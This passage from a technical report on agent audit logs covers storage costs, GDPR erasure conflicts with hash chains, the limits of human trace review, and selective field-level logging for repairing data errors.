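| Field | 341 entries, each with one old and one new value | 175 KB |
| Field, with lineage for the invoices | The same, plus one entry for each of the 200 invoices | 277 KB |

Field-level history takes about a fifth of the space of full record images here, because it doesn't copy unchanged fields. The advantage disappears if a typical update changes five or more fields, since each changed field needs its own entry. Either way, the whole morning's history takes less space than a typical phone photo.

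Shah and Kathrotia calculate that a fleet of agents making a million runs a day, with 1,000 recorded events per run, produces about half a terabyte of data daily, excluding the text the agents read and wrote. *SearchAuditor* (2026) reports that the failed search-agent runs it examined averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (pieces of text, each about four characters long), or roughly 260 kilobytes per run.

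The table below extends this to a million runs a day, kept for six months. It assumes a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month and 500 megabytes of screenshots per run. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that screenshots take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for 1,000 events.

| What the company keeps | Per run | Per day | After six months | Monthly bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event records | 0.5 MB | 0.5 TB | 94 TB | $1,900 |
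| The transcript, stored once | 0.26 MB | 0.26 TB | 48 TB | $950 |
| The whole prompt, saved again at every model call | 5 MB | 5 TB | 900 TB | $18,000 |
| Screenshots | 500 MB | 500 TB | 91,500 TB | $1.8 million |

The third row assumes 37 model calls per run and a prompt that grows steadily. These bills leave out the cost of writing and searching the data, and the processing overheads described in earlier sections. Those overheads range from under 1% for some monitoring tools to several times the normal running time for some provenance queries. Still, a company that can afford a million agent runs a day can afford to store their text. Screenshots cost more to store, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping only cropped regions or the differences between frames.

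### Personal data in the log

Benchmarks measure time and space, but not the legal burden of keeping old values. For example, account 17's old phone number is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and deleting it at the customer's request would break a hash chain that contains it.

The most detailed official guidance on this conflict concerns blockchains. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its guidelines in July 2026. They don't mention agents' logs, but a hash-chained log raises much the same problem. EDPB (2026) makes several points that would probably apply:

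- A company can't excuse a breach of the GDPR by pleading that deletion is technically impossible.
- Encrypted personal data is still personal data, and so is a hash of it.
- The lifetime of the chain is not automatically an acceptable retention period.
- If nobody designed for deletion, the company may have to delete the whole chain.

The board recommends keeping the data outside the chain, where the company can erase it, and putting only a proof of its existence on the chain. One such proof is a keyed hash. Anyone can recover a phone number from an ordinary hash by hashing every possible number, but doing this with a keyed hash requires the secret key. If a customer asks for erasure, the company deletes both the number and the key.

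Corrections may be easier to handle than erasures, because the EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes correct an earlier one that remains on the chain. The law may also require a company to keep data. The board notes that EU money-laundering rules require firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after the business relationship ends. A company therefore needs different expiry dates for different fields, which is difficult if it stores whole records.

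Finer tracking can reduce the amount of personal data in a log. If the company logs whole records, the agent's transaction copies 40 customers' phone numbers into the log twice, although the agent changed only discounts. A field-level log of the same transaction contains no phone numbers. Prompts can expose much more personal data, because an agent that loads all 1,000 accounts to find 40 of them puts every customer's details into its transcript.

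Logs also contain data about employees. A complete history of the accounts table shows what each clerk did, minute by minute. Spain's data protection authority, AEPD, says in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* that logs make agents' actions traceable but can turn into "hyper-surveillance" of users, and that a company might later reuse them for another purpose, such as training a model. AEPD advises companies to log only what traceability and security require, replace names with pseudonyms and set expiry periods. Where several business processes share one model, it suggests that the model's log keep only the origin and type of each request. Each process can then keep the content in a separate log under its own rules.

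Lineage makes it harder to delete data after a short period. If an agent saves something from a conversation in its long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the relevant part of the conversation for as long as the memory exists, because otherwise the memory's link to its source would point to deleted text. A customer's messages could then stay in storage for years because of a single remembered preference.

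### The argument for coarse tracking

Some companies may prefer to keep coarse records and rely on backups. They could argue that people quickly notice serious damage, that snapshots and branches can handle it, and that nobody reads detailed logs.

Deletions fit this description well. The car rental firms that used PocketOS could hardly miss that their reservations were gone. But serious damage isn't always obvious. The longest incident in Wu's study was a failing backup, which doesn't interrupt anyone's work but can make the next deletion permanent. A company with only coarse records depends heavily on its backups.

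Snapshots also become less useful with age. In the accounts example, employees make about 150 legitimate changes an hour. If the company found the wrong discounts after five eight-hour days, restoring the table would discard about 6,000 legitimate changes. Restoring only the discounts would still undo any discount changes employees had made since the snapshot. Even a company that relies on snapshots therefore needs a record of who or what made each change. A branch helps only if a reviewer recognises the error before the merge.

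### How much log material people can review

There is good evidence that people don't read detailed logs closely. In one of Wu's incidents, a component stopped filtering its data and logged this, but the message "scrolled past unread" for five days. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants in user studies of a web-browsing agent missed small but important errors in its trace. With a redesigned interface, 12 participants found errors faster. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which reviews research on how people read such traces, notes that an interface designed for finding errors improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. It also cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb.

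Reading a trace carefully takes a long time. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent traces with labelled errors, needed 30 to 40 minutes for a first pass through one trace, and almost two hours in total with four rounds of checking. If automatic checks flagged one in every thousand of the fleet's million daily runs, reading each flagged run for half an hour would take 500 hours a day, the work of about 63 full-time reviewers.

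More time doesn't guarantee the right answer either. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students looked for the decisive error in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. The error typically came 48 steps before the end. When two students examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. The best automatic method found the labelled step 24.1% of the time, but it used a fairly small model, so stronger ones would probably do better.

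Models can also help people decide what to read. *SearchAuditor* considered unguided reading of whole runs too slow, so it used a model to propose suspicious passages and had people check each one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, so such filtering could save a lot of time. But *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing long transcripts, warns that model-based scanners can overstate their confidence and that reviewers may read too much into the results.

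Over-broad lineage also wastes reviewers' time. If an employee needs five minutes to check an invoice, the 40 invoices identified by record-level lineage take a little over three hours, and 34 of them turn out to be correct. With table-level lineage, the employee has to check all 200, which takes nearly 17 hours. Finer lineage saves work here because the links between accounts and invoices are exact. For a model's decisions, recording more links can add work, because dependency explosion produces many false leads. Reviewers who keep finding nothing may then stop looking carefully.

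An unread log is still useful. Most of these studies concern reading an agent's entire transcript, whereas finding every discount that run r-58 changed takes seconds with a database query, even if nobody has opened the log before. But someone has to notice the error first, and checking results seems to work better for that. Wu found that spending 30 minutes a week looking at the system's output from a user's perspective caught more silent failures than the automated checks did. In the accounts example, comparing discounts with the discount policy every day would shorten the delay more than any additional logging.

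### Recording some things finely

The middle course is to record coarsely everywhere, record finely where an error would be serious, and recompute the rest on demand. The company would log the run, the responsible person and the approval for every tool call. For changes to discounts, bank details and access rights, it would also log the old and new values. It would keep SQL statements, old row versions and prompts for a limited time, and work out further lineage only when somebody had a question.

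Keeping screenshots for only 1% of runs would cut the fleet's screenshot storage from 500 terabytes a day to 5. Shah and Kathrotia also cite a finding that most of an agent's turns produce nothing that a recovery would need.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to choose the important fields in advance. Wu's review of 15 incidents suggests that this is hard. The system's automatic checks, as they stood before each incident, would not have fully caught any of them, and in 12 cases nobody had thought of checking for that kind of problem. It is probably easier to judge which errors would be serious than to predict which will happen, but this can change too. For example, a wrong phone number matters more once the company starts confirming refunds by text message.

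There's little reason to be selective about recording the values that agents write. At half a kilobyte per entry, a company can record the old and new value of every field an agent changes, and give personal data a shorter expiry date. It makes more sense to be selective about screenshots, full prompts and lineage through long model contexts, where storage, privacy risk or the number of false leads grows quickly.

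A selective log also has to show what it leaves out. While Wu was investigating the failed backup, the operating system blocked some of the diagnostic tools, which then returned empty results that Wu's system recorded as normal. Similarly, if an auditor finds no entry for account 17's phone number, it could be because nobody changed the number or because the company doesn't track phone numbers. The log should store its own settings, with the dates they changed, so that the auditor can tell which.

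### Where research is thin

Researchers have paid much more attention to what agents store than to how to repair it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and a work could count towards several topics.

| Topic | Works out of 435 |
| --- | --- |
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
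| Provenance | 153 |
| Audit | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rollback | 27 |

None of the 435 sources reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information has been corrupted, or what resources it takes. STRATUS and RAC measured recovery, but mainly from failed tasks rather than from errors that had gone unnoticed in stored data.

Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates, not a census. They searched for work on rollback, deletion and similar subjects, so the share of such work in agent research as a whole may be even smaller. A second person classified 236 of the works without seeing the first labels, and the two sets agreed fairly well (0.82 for the stages of storage and repair, and 0.74 for properties such as provenance). The share of works on forgetting, audit or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though rollback alone stayed below 10%.

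Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing among the open problems in their survey. There is little direct evidence on how granularity affects repairs. Shah and Kathrotia compared logs with different kinds of information about the agent, but they didn't vary how finely the logs recorded the agent's changes to data. A useful experiment would plant the same errors in several copies of a database, give auditors table-, record- or field-level histories, and measure how long repairs take and how many legitimate changes they destroy.
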